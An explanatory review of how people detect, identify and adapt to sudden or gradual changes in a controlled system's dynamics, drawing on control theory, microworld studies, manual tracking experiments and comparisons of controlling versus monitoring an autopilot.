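# How people control systems whose dynamics change during operation

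## What does it mean for a system to change while someone is controlling it?

When people drive a car, fly an aircraft or run a chemical plant, they act on a system, watch what it does and choose the next action based on the result. With practice, they learn what to expect from each action. Engineers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all studied what happens when those expectations become wrong during operation because a part has failed, a road has frozen or a software update has changed how a machine responds. These fields often use different words for the same thing, so the vocabulary needs some care.

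### State, input and dynamics

When a driver keeps a car in its lane, the input is the angle of the steering wheel, which the driver chooses. The car's position, heading and speed make up its state. Patel's university lecture notes, *Modeling in State Space, Equilibrium, and Linearization*, define the state as the smallest set of variables that, together with all later inputs, determines what the system does from then on. Position alone is not enough, because a car in the middle of the lane will soon leave it if the car is pointing at the ditch.

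A system's dynamics are the rule that determines its next state from its present state and the input, and a parameter is a number in that rule. One important parameter is the gain, which sets how strongly the system responds to an input. In a car, the gain sets how sharply the car turns for a given turn of the wheel. Without calculating any of this, drivers use feedback control, which means repeatedly comparing where the car is with where it should be and steering to reduce the difference. This lets them correct a small misjudgement a moment later. They also rely on an internal model, a learned expectation of how the car will respond.

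Now the road ices over. The car may have the same position, heading and speed as it had a minute ago, and the driver may turn the wheel by the same angle, but the car turns less. A change of dynamics means that the same state and the same input now lead to a different next state. Control engineers call a system time-varying if the rule that determines its next state depends on the time, and time-invariant if it does not. Patel mentions one cause, a mass that falls as fuel burns. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word nonstationary. Stationary in this sense means that the dynamics stay the same, so a car travelling at 100 km/h along a dry road is stationary.

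A car may end up somewhere the driver didn't expect for reasons other than ice. It may have been pointing slightly to the right, so its state changed according to the usual rule. A gust may have pushed it, which is an outside disturbance. Small bumps, an unsteady hand and imperfect eyesight may also have added noise, which makes outcomes vary at random while the dynamics stay the same. After a gust or a bump, the driver should correct the position and go on steering as before, but on ice the driver has to steer differently because the car responds differently to the wheel.

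Machine-learning research on concept drift makes the same distinction, defining drift as a change in the rule behind a stream of data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers and noise from the definition, and adds that observers see the underlying rule only indirectly, through samples.

### A system with one equation

A very small system is enough to show what a change does to someone who carries on as before. Let x be the distance from the target, u the input and b the gain:

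x(next) = x + b·u

The operator learned the system when b was 1 and applies u = −0.8x, which removes 80 per cent of the error at each step when b is 1. For any value of b, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8b. The table shows the error after various changes when the system starts at rest with an error of 10 and the operator keeps using the same rule.

| Change | Error from step to step |
|---|---|
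| None (b = 1) | 10, 2, 0.4 |
| Gain rises by a quarter (b = 1.25) | 10, 0, 0 |
| Gain doubles (b = 2) | 10, −6, 3.6 |
| Gain triples (b = 3) | 10, −14, 19.6 |
| Sign reverses (b = −1) | 10, 18, 32.4 |
| Input takes effect one step late | 10, 10, 2, −6, −7.6 |
| Input changes the speed, not the position | 10, 10, 2, −14, −31.6 |

Doubling the gain makes the operator overshoot, but the error still shrinks. At b = 2.5, the error swings between 10 and −10 forever, and above that, every correction makes it larger. With the sign reversed, each correction pushes the system further from the target on the same side.

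In the row for b = 1.25, the error vanishes in a single step. The change has improved performance, so an operator who monitors only performance has no reason to suspect it. Any gain between 1 and 1.5 removes the error at least as fast as the original did. But the operator's internal model is still wrong, and the gain can now increase by a smaller factor before control fails. Doubling it from 1.25 gives 2.5, the threshold at which the error oscillates endlessly, while after a doubling from 1 the error still dies out.

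The last two rows show a change of delay and a change of order. The order is the number of variables in the state, so a system whose input sets the speed has order two, for position and speed. The two changes call for different remedies, but they produce identical numbers for the first two steps. The errors differ only at the third step, where one goes to −6 and the other to −14.

The same arithmetic separates the possible causes of a surprise. At 10, the operator applies −8 and expects to reach 2. That move would be only a change in the state. Suppose the display shows −6 instead. The prediction error, observed minus expected, is −8, and the operator cannot yet know why. The operator responds to −6 with an input of 4.8. The next value is −1.2 if a single outside blow caused the surprise, −9.2 if a steady push of −8 per step has set in, 6.8 if the display misread a true value of 2, and 3.6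 if the gain has doubled. One further action is enough to distinguish the four causes if there is no other noise, but with noise on every reading it may take many.

Whether the operator notices a change also depends on where the system is when it happens. At the target the operator applies no input, so the value of b makes no difference. The gain can therefore triple without the operator noticing until something knocks the system off target. The surprise that a changed gain produces is proportional to the input, so small corrections reveal little.

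### Form, object and cause

A system can change in different ways. A step change happens all at once; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives equipment failure and unforeseen weather as examples. In drift, a parameter changes little by little, which *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes as a smooth, continuous change in the parameters of one or more equations. A system can also switch back and forth, as a car does when it passes between dry tarmac and patches of ice. The machine-learning literature has another category, confusingly called gradual drift, in which an old rule and a new one coexist for a while and the new one appears more and more often. A road freezing over patch by patch is an example, because each patch brings a step change even though the overall trend is slow.

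Switching affects which past experience is worth remembering. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys AI models that adapt by using a record of their recent interactions, without retraining. Old entries in that record can mislead the model after a change, but they can become useful again if the earlier conditions return. Likewise, the driver should not discard everything learned on dry roads after reaching a patch of ice.

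Learning is possible only if the change is limited in some way. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of programs that learn by trial and error in changing environments, notes that arbitrary change leaves no consistent signal to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly make one of two assumptions. One is that the speed of change has a ceiling, which for the gain means |b(t) − b(t′)| < C·|t − t′| for some constant C, so a recent estimate cannot be far off. The other is that the rule can jump but stays constant between jumps, so all the evidence since the last jump concerns the same rule.

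The table covers changes in gain, sign, delay and order, all of which belong to the dynamics. Run and Ding also list changes in the reward, which amount to a new goal, and changes in the observation channel. A broken speedometer, for example, does not change the car's dynamics, although a driver who trusts it may well conclude that the engine has lost power.

The cause of a change matters because the operator's own actions may be responsible. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls a change passive if it does not depend on what the agent does, active if it does, and hybrid if it depends on only some of the agent's actions. A change in the weather is passive, while wear is active, as when a driver brakes hard all the way down a mountain, which heats the brakes and weakens them.

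A less obvious cause of change is a machine that learns while acting on the same system as the person. If the machine follows a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, the person can treat its behaviour as part of the dynamics, because the system's response, averaged over the machine's possible actions, also follows a fixed rule. When the machine learns, as self-adjusting aircraft controllers do, that average shifts. The system is then nonstationary for the person even if nothing physical has changed.

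One could object that the rule never really changes. In the one-equation system, we can define the state as the pair (x, b) instead of x alone and extend the rule to describe how b moves. The apparent change of dynamics is then a change in a variable that nobody was tracking. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* states the general result that a process whose transitions or rewards change over time is equivalent to an unchanging process with time as a hidden part of its state. This is correct, and it lets theorists treat the whole system as having well-defined long-run behaviour.

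Whether an event counts as a change of dynamics depends partly on what the operator can observe and has already built into their internal model. A driver can plan around ice they can see, but they notice hidden ice only when the car responds wrongly.

### Why most microworlds keep their rules fixed

Much of what psychologists know about how people learn to control unfamiliar systems comes from microworlds. *CODEM* (2025), which presents one such platform, describes microworlds as rule-based computer simulations that reproduce the dynamics of real systems while leaving the experimenter in control. In the sugar factory, a well-known early example, participants try to hold production at a set level by choosing how many workers to employ. Lohhausen, a much more complex microworld, simulates a town with about 2,000 variables, and the participant plays its all-powerful mayor.

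The obvious way to study changing dynamics would be to alter a microworld's rules halfway through. Few experimenters have done so, and the reason seems to lie in what they wanted to measure. Funke (1993), in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, complained that nobody could say what counted as success for the mayor of Lohhausen, or whether participants had learned anything by the end. He proposed that researchers should always be able to compare a solution with an optimal one, and built his own microworlds on a single general equation:

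y(next) = A·y + B·x

Here x stands for the quantities participants set, y for the quantities they try to control, and A and B for tables of fixed weights. In the SINUS system, the quantities are numbers of creatures on an invented planet. According to one line of the equation, next week's number of "Sisen" equals 2 times the number of Mukern, plus 0.5 times the number of Raskeln, plus 0.9 times the present number of Sisen. Participants explore the system for four blocks, draw a diagram of what they think affects what, and try to reach target numbers of creatures in a fifth block. Funke scored the diagram by comparing its links with the weights in the program and counting how many were correct and how many were false.

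That scoring needs one correct answer. If the 0.9 became 1.1 midway through exploration, a diagram that was right about the first half would be wrong about the second, and a low score could reflect either poor learning or outdated learning. Funke varied the weights only between groups. In one experiment with 24 participants, eight to a group, he changed how strongly two of the creature populations drove their own growth or decline. Control was worst in the group where both populations did so (mean error score 5.18, against 3.86 with neither and 3.70 with one), while the diagrams did not differ reliably. The result is tentative because the groups are small and his significance threshold was a lenient 10 per cent. But it suggests that knowing a system's structure and being able to control it are separate achievements, which is a reason to measure both.

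Later researchers kept the habit. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, still counted being able to derive the optimal solution among the advantages of formal systems, while conceding that they lose some realism. Davis, Bramley and colleagues (2018), in *A Causal Model Approach to Dynamic Control*, had people control a set of linked sliders in two 20-second phases. The target region moved between phases but the links stayed the same, and participants had to show that they understood this before they could begin.

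Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, note the same preference for unchanging problems in studies of how people trade off gathering information against collecting rewards, and guess that these problems are popular because the inference is simpler. They also see a drawback. People live in a changing world and may bring strategies suited to it into the laboratory, such as rechecking something they have already settled, which looks like a mistake in a task with fixed rules.

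Scoring people takes more work when the correct answer keeps changing, because the experimenter needs a model of what an ideal learner would believe at each moment, given the evidence so far. Navarro and Newell built such a model for a simple guessing game by including a small probability, on every trial, that the world has changed.

### Detecting, identifying and altering

When a system's dynamics change, the operator must detect the change, identify the new dynamics, and adjust their own control to suit. In *The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes*, Miller and Elkind (1967) modelled how trained controllers perform these three tasks when the system's gain or sign changes, and tested the model against human behaviour.

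In the one-equation system, detection starts from the surprise of −8. Navarro and Newell stress that a learner can only keep comparing observations with expectations and infer that something has changed, so detection does not end in certainty. Without noise, identification takes one division. An input of −8 moved the state by −16, so b is now 2. To remove 80 per cent of the error per step again, the operator then has to apply −0.4x instead of −0.8x.

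People can sometimes skip the middle task. An operator who notices the system overshooting may halve every correction without working out why it overshoots. If the gain has tripled, this works well, and the error goes 10, −2, 0.4. If the sign has reversed, the error still grows, though more slowly, going 10, 14, 19.6, because the smaller corrections still push in the wrong direction. And if the input now sets the speed, no multiple of x, however small, will bring the error to zero; the operator must also respond to the speed. A quick recovery from a rise in gain is therefore poor evidence that the operator has understood what changed.

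## How quickly do people adjust when a vehicle's handling suddenly changes?

Skilled operators usually adjust to a sudden change in a vehicle's handling within a few seconds. The evidence comes mainly from tracking tasks, a laboratory form of steering. A participant uses a control stick to keep a simulated vehicle on a target moving across a screen. The target's path looks random but is a sum of sine waves. Partway through, without warning, the computer changes how the vehicle responds to the stick.

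### Displays and dynamics

A compensatory display shows only the error, the distance between vehicle and target. When the error grows, the participant cannot see whether the target has moved or the vehicle has strayed. A pursuit display shows the target and the vehicle separately, so the participant can watch how the vehicle responds to the stick. Most experiments on changing dynamics have used compensatory displays, but these are the exception in real life, as Barragan (2023) points out in *Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics*.

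The experimenters use a few simple kinds of dynamics. With a pure gain, the position of the stick sets the position of the vehicle. With a single integrator, the stick sets the vehicle's speed, so holding it to one side moves the vehicle steadily. With a double integrator, the stick sets the acceleration, so the vehicle keeps moving after the stick returns to the centre. The one-equation system in the previous section is a single integrator that moves in steps, and it becomes a double integrator in the last row of that section's table.

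In some of the earliest of these experiments, Young and colleagues (1964) suddenly changed a vehicle's gain or its polarity, which determines whether pushing the stick right moves the vehicle right or left. They divided the operator's response into detection, identification and modification, the three tasks that Miller and Elkind later modelled. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) summarizes this work and reports that the whole process generally takes 2 to 5 seconds, depending on the type of change. Barragan argues that only detection is clearly separate, and that identification and modification may happen at the same time.

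### From the old control to the new

In their NASA report *Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics*, Weir and Phatak (1967) divided the same few seconds according to what the operator does with the stick. They drew on recordings that Elkind and colleagues had made at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. To hide the change, Elkind's team set their equipment to switch to the new dynamics only when the old and new outputs nearly agreed, so the displayed error did not jump. The equipment also waited until the target was moving fast enough, because an operator who is giving no input may not notice the change.

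At first, the operator keeps controlling the vehicle as before, a stage that Weir and Phatak call retention. The error grows because the old corrections no longer suit the vehicle. In one recording of a change from a pure gain to a single integrator, this stage lasted about half a second. By its end, the operator has noticed a change but does not yet know the new dynamics.

A brief, forceful correction follows. In the model, the operator makes the fastest correction possible, which for a double integrator means a large push one way, a large push the other way, and then a return to the centre. Suppose the vehicle is standing still 8 cm from the target, and this push accelerates it at 8 cm/s². Pushing towards the target for one second covers 4 cm and brings the vehicle to 8 cm/s. Pushing the other way for one second covers the remaining 4 cm and stops it. The moment to reverse the stick comes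 when

distance remaining = speed² / (2 × acceleration)

which here is 64/16, or 4 cm. An operator who reverses a tenth of a second late has 3.16 cm left but needs 4.84 cm to stop, and overshoots by 1.68 cm. A single integrator needs only one push, so the operator only has to time the release.

The last stage begins when the error and the rate at which it is changing are both small again. The operator then switches to the steady control that suits the new dynamics. Weir and Phatak also considered models in which the operator's control changes continuously, but Sadoff's earlier recordings of pilots coping with simulated failures showed the error moving through distinct levels.

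Weir and Phatak suggest that the forceful correction may also help operators identify the new dynamics, because each kind of system responds differently when they reverse the stick. With a pure gain, the vehicle's position jumps. With a single integrator, its speed jumps, and with a double integrator, only its acceleration jumps, so the error changes direction gradually.

In two of the recordings, the operator first reversed the stick even though the polarity had not changed, then corrected the mistake. The experimenters had mixed these runs with others in which the polarity did change. Weir and Phatak suggest that reversing first was a sensible gamble, because an operator who failed to reverse when necessary could lose control, while an unnecessary reversal was easy to undo. If so, the operator's first response depends on the changes they have come to expect as well as the one that has just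 happened.

The evidence for the model is limited. For the simpler dynamics, Weir and Phatak show five recordings, two of them from relatively unskilled operators. The operator adapted within about 3 seconds in all five, but some recordings contain extra reversals. Weir and Phatak argued that a single set of near-optimal data would be enough to validate the model as a limiting case. On that standard, the forceful correction describes what a good operator can do, and how often operators do it remains an open question.

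The experiments also included changes to unstable dynamics, in which the vehicle's speed grows by itself. The speed would double about every three and a half seconds in the mildest case shown and about every half-second in the most severe. The eight successful runs were about half of those attempted. In the others, the operator lost control and the experimenters stopped the run. The fast adaptation times for these changes therefore come only from successful runs.

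### A boundary around normal error

Weir and Phatak's model does not predict how long retention lasts, because it has no rule for when the operator notices the change. Phatak and Bekey (1969) included such a rule in their supervisory control algorithm. On a graph of error rate against error, the operator's position wanders around the centre during normal tracking. Phatak and Bekey drew a boundary around this region and proposed that the operator detects a change when either the error or the error rate crosses it.

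After that, the algorithm makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, based on further boundaries and on when the error rate changes sign, to determine which dynamics now apply. A higher-level "supervisor" then switches to the matching control rule. Phatak and Bekey developed the algorithm with simulated vertical take-off aircraft whose stabilising feedback failed. According to van Ham's *Adaptive Manual Control* (2021), they used four sets of dynamics, each harder to control than the last, and the experimental support for the algorithm came from operators who had trained on the possible dynamics. Because the algorithm chooses from a list of known systems, it doesn't account for how someone would learn a system that is not on the list.

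More than fifty years later, van Ham and colleagues measured how long people took to notice a change in dynamics. Six students with experience of tracking tasks controlled the pitch of a simulated aircraft on a compensatory display. In every run, the dynamics changed from approximately a single integrator to approximately a double integrator, at a time that varied between 33 and 44.5 seconds. The participants had to track as accurately as possible and press a button on the stick when they noticed the change. Across 96 runs, the median delay between the change and the button press was 6.6 seconds. Participants pressed before the change three times and missed it once.

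Phatak and Bekey set the limit for both error and error rate at twice the largest error rate that occurs in normal tracking. In the new experiment, this was about 12 standard deviations of the error and 6 of the error rate (the standard deviation measures how widely a quantity normally varies). This limit was so far above normal variation that the algorithm would have detected only 7.3 per cent of the changes, all of them late.

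Van Ham and colleagues then tried limits between 2 and 6 standard deviations. They expected detection between 2.2 and 7.4 seconds after the change, a period taken from an earlier experiment, and counted any alarm before that as early. Limits below 2.5 produced only early alarms, because normal tracking often reaches such values. A limit of 3.9 gave the best match, with 9.38 per cent early and 11.5 per cent missed detections. Some of the early alarms may have been correct but faster than a person would be.

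| Timing | Participants' button presses | Limit of 3.9 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.25% | 9.38% |
| Expected | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| Late | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| No detection | 1.05% | 11.5% |

The similar totals support the rule less than they appear to, because the researchers chose the limit using the same runs they tested it on. The totals also don't show whether the rule and the participants were early or late on the same runs, and the rule missed eleven changes while the participants missed one. The experiment does show that people notice changes long before the error reaches the old limits.

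### Adjusting without noticing

The median delay of 6.6 seconds is longer than the 2 to 5 seconds that full adaptation is supposed to take. Pressing the button explains little of the difference, because van Ham and colleagues allowed only 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for it. One explanation is that people can begin adapting before they know anything has changed. Weir and Phatak cite experiments in which operators adapted to changes of gain in 2 to 3 seconds without being aware of them. When the gain was reduced slightly, operators noticed it only long after they had finished adapting.

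If this is right, researchers need to measure how people are steering as well as when they press a button. Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues (2025), in *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series*, did both. Eight participants performed a similar compensatory task, and in three-quarters of the runs the vehicle changed from a single to a double integrator, either in about a third of a second or over about 15 seconds. During each run, a computer repeatedly fitted a simple model of the participant, which in outline is

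stick movement = A × error + B × error rate

with a delay of 0.28 seconds and some smoothing to represent the muscles. A double integrator requires the operator to respond more strongly to the error rate, so B should rise after the change. It rose in all eight participants, in some cases to more than double its earlier value.

The participants detected 88 per cent of the changes correctly. Their median detection delay was 5.2 seconds for the sudden change and 11.4 seconds for the gradual one. Plaetinck and colleagues measured both delays from the midpoint of the change, so in the gradual condition participants typically responded about four seconds after the change ended. Most participants waited until the change was almost complete, even though the vehicle had been getting harder to control for some time.

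Two algorithms checked the estimates of B for adaptation. One compared B with its values in runs without a change, and the other compared it with its recent average. Each reported adaptation if B stayed outside the normal range for three seconds. The second algorithm put the start of adaptation at a median of 6.9 seconds after the midpoint of the gradual change, about 4.5 seconds before the participants' median button press. After the sudden change, the algorithms and the participants had similar delays.

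The 4.5-second lead fits the idea that people adjust before they notice, but it is not strong evidence. The algorithm's median comes only from the runs it classified correctly, which were only 42 per cent of the gradual runs. Plaetinck and colleagues also counted its alarms as errors if they came more than about 19 seconds after the midpoint, while participants could press later and still be correct, which favours the algorithm. But the estimate of B relies on the past few seconds of steering, so it lags behind the participant's behaviour, and adaptation may have begun before the algorithm detected it.

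In the early 1960s, Sheridan studied changes of intermediate speed, in which the vehicle went from a pure gain to a single integrator, or the reverse, over about 6 seconds. Weir and Phatak report that the operators' average error took about 13 seconds to settle. They don't treat this as evidence against fast adaptation. When the dynamics change more slowly than people adapt, the settling time depends partly on the vehicle. They suggest that Sheridan measured the final adjustment to the new dynamics, not the response to a sudden change.

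### Detecting a change when the error stays small

So far, every explanation of detection has relied on the error becoming unusually large or changing unusually fast. Operators may instead compare the vehicle's response with the one they expect from their internal model. Under both explanations, operators should detect a change from a single to a double integrator, because the vehicle behaves unexpectedly and the error grows. A change from a double to a single integrator is a better way to distinguish between the two explanations.

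Suppose an operator accustomed to a double integrator holds the stick slightly to one side and expects the vehicle's speed to rise from 1 to 2 to 3 cm/s. If the system has changed to a single integrator, the speed stays at 1 cm/s. The gap between expected and actual speed grows from 0 to 1 to 2 cm/s, even if the vehicle is still close to the target. When Barragan simulated an operator who never adapted to this change, tracking got worse but the system remained stable.

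Barragan then tested people on both changes with a pursuit display. The analysis covers fifteen participants and excludes a sixteenth who tracked poorly. Each completed 30 runs, 18 of them with a change, and responded to changes by pressing a button on a second joystick in the other hand. They responded much faster than participants in the earlier experiments, and almost as fast when the vehicle became easier to control as when it became harder.

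| Experiment | Participants | Display | Change | Median delay of button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Ham and colleagues | 6 | Compensatory | Single to double integrator | 6.6 s |
| Plaetinck and colleagues | 8 | Compensatory | Single to double, sudden | 5.2 s |
| Plaetinck and colleagues | 8 | Compensatory | Single to double, gradual | 11.4 s |
| Barragan | 15 | Pursuit | Single to double integrator | 1.73 s |
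| Barragan | 15 | Pursuit | Double to single integrator | 1.83 s |

The pursuit display, which lets people see the vehicle respond to the stick, may explain this result, but Barragan also made the two sets of dynamics more distinct, moved the button to the other hand and had participants steer sideways instead of controlling pitch. Isolating the display's effect would require an experiment that changes only the display.

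For the change from a single to a double integrator, a rule that detects a change when the error exceeds 3.6 standard deviations correctly classified 88.9 per cent of the runs, including those without a change, and 84.4 per cent of the runs that Barragan had set aside for checking. The limit is close to the 3.9 that van Ham and colleagues found. The rule was less good at matching when participants responded in the 80 runs where both it and the participant detected the change. In 42 of these, the error crossed the limit an average of 0.61 seconds before the participant pressed the button, which is about the time a person needs to react. In the other 38, the participant pressed first, by an average of 6.62 seconds, so crossing the limit cannot have prompted the response.

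The error limit failed for the opposite change. Barragan tried limits on the error, the vehicle's position and the stick's position, and on how fast each was changing. None classified more than half of the runs correctly, which is no better than always answering "no change", since half of the runs had no change. Yet the participants missed this change only once across all the runs that had it.

A limit on the vehicle's acceleration did far better, with an accuracy of 99.4 per cent, but it is a poor model of a person. In 29 runs, the acceleration crossed the limit within 0.03 seconds of the change, before the change was complete and much sooner than anyone could react. This is probably because the vehicle's speed jumps to the value that the stick now sets, causing a brief spike in acceleration. Barragan notes that people are bad at judging acceleration by eye. In the published version of the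 study, *Predicting Human Operators' Detection of Time-Varying Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics*, Barragan, Pool and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that both models consistently underestimate how long people take, although the error limit was also sometimes too slow, with 38 late detections in the thesis.

Barragan's recordings suggest that people may instead be using the relationship between the stick and the vehicle's motion. With a double integrator, the vehicle's acceleration is proportional to the stick's position, but after the change, its speed is proportional to the stick's position. All the button presses came after the new relationship between stick and speed had appeared and the old one between stick and acceleration no longer held. The internal-model account predicts this timing, but the timing doesn't prove that participants were tracking the relationship.

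*Predicting Human Detection of Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics in Manual Control* (Eppenga, Pool and colleagues, 2026) turned the internal-model account into a working model. The model continually predicts the vehicle's response and detects a change when the observed response differs enough from the prediction. In simulated pursuit tracking, it detected nearly every change, with a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent, and its average detection times matched those of people in experiments.

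However, Eppenga and colleagues tested the model on the change from a single to a double integrator, where a limit on the error also works reasonably well. The change from a double to a single integrator would be a harder and more useful test. If the model also reproduced the participants' delays run by run in that test, the internal-model account would have a clear advantage. For now, that account fits Barragan's data better, mainly because people quickly detect a change that does not make the error unusually large. The unnoticed changes of gain also support it, since people adapted to them without any error large enough to attract their attention.

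### Trained participants who expect a change

The participants in the Delft experiments were few and skilled. All six in van Ham and colleagues' experiment had done tracking experiments before. Barragan chose people who had tracked well in the past or had hobbies that usually go with good tracking, such as fast-paced video games or simulator racing. All of them steered the vehicle themselves rather than watching a machine steer it.

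The participants had also practised with both sets of dynamics beforehand, so once they detected a change, they had only one alternative to consider and already knew how to control it. Their delays therefore show how quickly people can switch between two familiar systems. A pilot whose aircraft has been damaged in an unfamiliar way would also have to learn how to fly it.

Participants also expected a change, which speeds up detection but can cause false alarms. In van Ham and colleagues' experiment, the dynamics changed in every measured run, so a participant who pressed the button was always right that the run contained a change. Plaetinck and colleagues included 47 runs without a change, and participants pressed the button in 15 of them. Six of those presses came from one of the eight participants, who had not realised that leaving the button alone was an option. Without that person, the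 figure was still 9 of 41. Plaetinck and colleagues warn that pilots in normal operation don't expect a change and may react differently.

Sadoff's experiments in the early 1960s came closer to real flight. Skilled test pilots sat in a stationary or moving cab and controlled a simulated aircraft while part of its stabilising system failed. In the stationary cab, they generally adapted in 3 to 6 seconds. In the moving cab with a conventional centre stick, most failures of the pitch-damping system led to larger errors and longer adaptation times. A side stick with an arm support greatly reduced this effect, which suggests that the cab's movement was disturbing the pilots' control of the stick. Weir and Phatak could not fully explain the difference between the two cabs and conceded that it might limit the use of their model in flight, for which they had developed it.

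## Is a change easier to detect when controlling the system or when watching a machine control it?

People usually notice a change in dynamics sooner when they are controlling the system, although in one experiment they also missed more of the changes. With some other kinds of fault, people do better when watching. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, argued that designers should consider this when deciding whether a pilot should fly or watch an autopilot.

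Young and Ephrath reached contradictory results. Young found that people watching a machine control the system took two to five times as long to detect changes of order and gain as people controlling it themselves. Ephrath found that in a simulated landing task, people watching detected failures faster and missed fewer of them.

### Tracking against an autopilot

Wickens and Kessel tested five male students on a basic flying course. The target moved in two dimensions on a pursuit display. The stick normally set mainly the cursor's speed, but after the change it set mainly the cursor's acceleration, much like the change from a single to a double integrator in the previous section. Each participant tracked the target in half the trials and watched an autopilot track it in the other half. The autopilot followed a fixed rule, with a time delay chosen so that it tracked about as well as that participant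 did.

The dynamics changed four or six times in each 150-second trial, and participants pulled a trigger when they noticed. If they didn't respond within six seconds, the system began to return to normal and the change counted as missed. In preliminary tests, participants had most often responded about three seconds after the change.

All five participants responded faster when controlling the system than when watching a machine control it, but on average they detected fewer of the changes when controlling. The second task was to keep an unstable cursor centred with the other hand.

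| Condition | Detected while controlling | Detected while monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No second task | 48% | 69% |
| Easier second task | 40% | 64% |
| Harder second task | 35% | 52% |

When controlling without the second task, participants gave false alarms in 12 per cent of the six-second intervals that contained no change, compared with 14 per cent when monitoring. Wickens and Kessel combined detections and false alarms into one index, on which controllers were only slightly less accurate. But a gap of 21 percentage points in detections would matter in a cockpit. It may also explain some of the difference in speed, because the average delay leaves out missed changes. People who notice a change either early or not at all will therefore have a short average delay.

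The second task reduced detection in both modes, and Wickens and Kessel found no sign that it altered the advantage of controlling. They had reported in a conference paper of the same year and title, based on three participants, that the advantage grew as workload increased. In their next experiment, the second task hurt controllers more than monitors. The differences between these results are hard to interpret with so few participants.

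### What the controller feels and the monitor sees

Successful control can hide a change. Suppose the gain doubles in the one-equation system from the first section. An autopilot that continues to apply −0.8x produces errors of 10, −6 and 3.6, and anyone watching can see the overshoot. A person who adapts immediately and applies −0.4x produces errors of 10, 2 and 0.4, the same as before the change. Only the inputs differ, falling in size from −8 and −1.6 to −4 and −0.8. The person holding the stick may feel this difference, but someone who sees only the error cannot detect it.

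Young's monitors watched the error produced by another person, who was adapting to the change. Wickens and Kessel's monitors watched an autopilot that never adapted, so they saw the full effect of the change on the error.

The recordings fit this account. After a change, the controllers moved the stick faster, and the error grew less than under the autopilot. Their detections accumulated quickly for a little over a second and then more slowly than the monitors' did. Wickens and Kessel concluded that controllers first noticed the change in their own hand movements, and that those who missed this cue had to rely on the error, which they were already reducing.

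Proprioception is the sense of one's own movements and muscular effort. Gawron (2019) describes a later test of its role in *Is Something Wrong?*, a MITRE review. Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that offered 520 grams of resistance with one that offered none. They expected people to detect fewer changes without the resistance, but people did not. The force on the hand therefore seems unnecessary, though participants could still feel where their hand was and knew what they had just told the system to do.

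### Skill that transfers in one direction

In the 1977 experiment, the same people both controlled and monitored, so anything they learned in one mode could have helped or hindered them in the other. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) separated the two modes by having eighteen participants work in three groups for six days. One group controlled for three days and then monitored, another monitored and then controlled, and a third monitored throughout.

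This time, controllers were both faster and more accurate than monitors. *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens's conference report on the experiment, puts their advantage on a combined speed and accuracy score at roughly five times that in the first experiment. The monitors performed about as well as those in the first experiment, so the whole improvement came from the controllers. Kessel and Wickens suspected that switching between modes had led the earlier participants to rely on visual cues even when they were using the control stick.

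People who had controlled the system for three days were later better at monitoring it than people who had not. People who had monitored it for three days and then continued monitoring showed no such benefit, so familiarity with the laboratory and the display probably does not explain the difference. Prior monitoring also did little to help people control the system. Those who had monitored first did better on the first day of controlling, but this advantage disappeared by the second day, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable.

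The result suggests that controlling a system teaches people which visible movements follow from which inputs, and that they can still use this knowledge when they later only watch. Kessel and Wickens concluded that people who had controlled the system manually relied on different perceptual cues when monitoring than people who had not. Each group had only six people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, so a pilot who last flew by hand a year ago may have lost it.

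### Why monitors did better in landing simulations

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings*, found the opposite with 15 professional pilots. The pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside view. They flew it by hand, left it to the autopilot, or controlled one axis (sideways or up and down) while the autopilot controlled the other. According to Gawron, they took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were flying themselves, and they missed failures only on such an axis.

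Flying a landing by hand takes more attention than following a target on a screen. Gawron's review states that workload rose with the amount of automation, but the abstract of Ephrath and Curry's paper states that workload was lowest when pilots monitored and highest when they controlled. Detection time did not rise steadily with workload, so workload cannot fully explain it. Ephrath and Curry concluded that whether pilots controlled or monitored had an effect of its own.

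The type of failure probably explains part of that effect. In the landing studies, the aircraft deviated from its path, but its response to the controls stayed the same. In Ephrath's earlier version, it gradually shifted to one side. A pilot can correct such a shift as if wind had caused it, without learning a new way to steer. As Wickens and Kessel pointed out, the pilot's hand movements then provide little or no evidence of a failure, so the pilot has the workload of controlling without an extra cue.

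| Study | What changed | What monitors watched | Who detected it faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Order or gain | A person who adapted | Controllers |
| Ephrath | Flight path | An autopilot that did not adapt | Monitors |
| Wickens and Kessel | Order | An autopilot that did not adapt | Controllers, with more misses |
| Kessel and Wickens | Order | An autopilot that did not adapt | Controllers, with greater accuracy |
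| Ephrath and Curry | Flight path | An autopilot | Monitors |

Gawron concludes that people detect changes better by monitoring when the control task is complex, and by controlling when it is simple. One experiment in the review fits this poorly. Parasuraman and colleagues had people track a target and manage fuel by hand while either running an engine manually or monitoring an automatic system that ran it. Even with the two other tasks, participants detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they ran the engine themselves, compared with less than 40 per cent when they monitored the automatic system.

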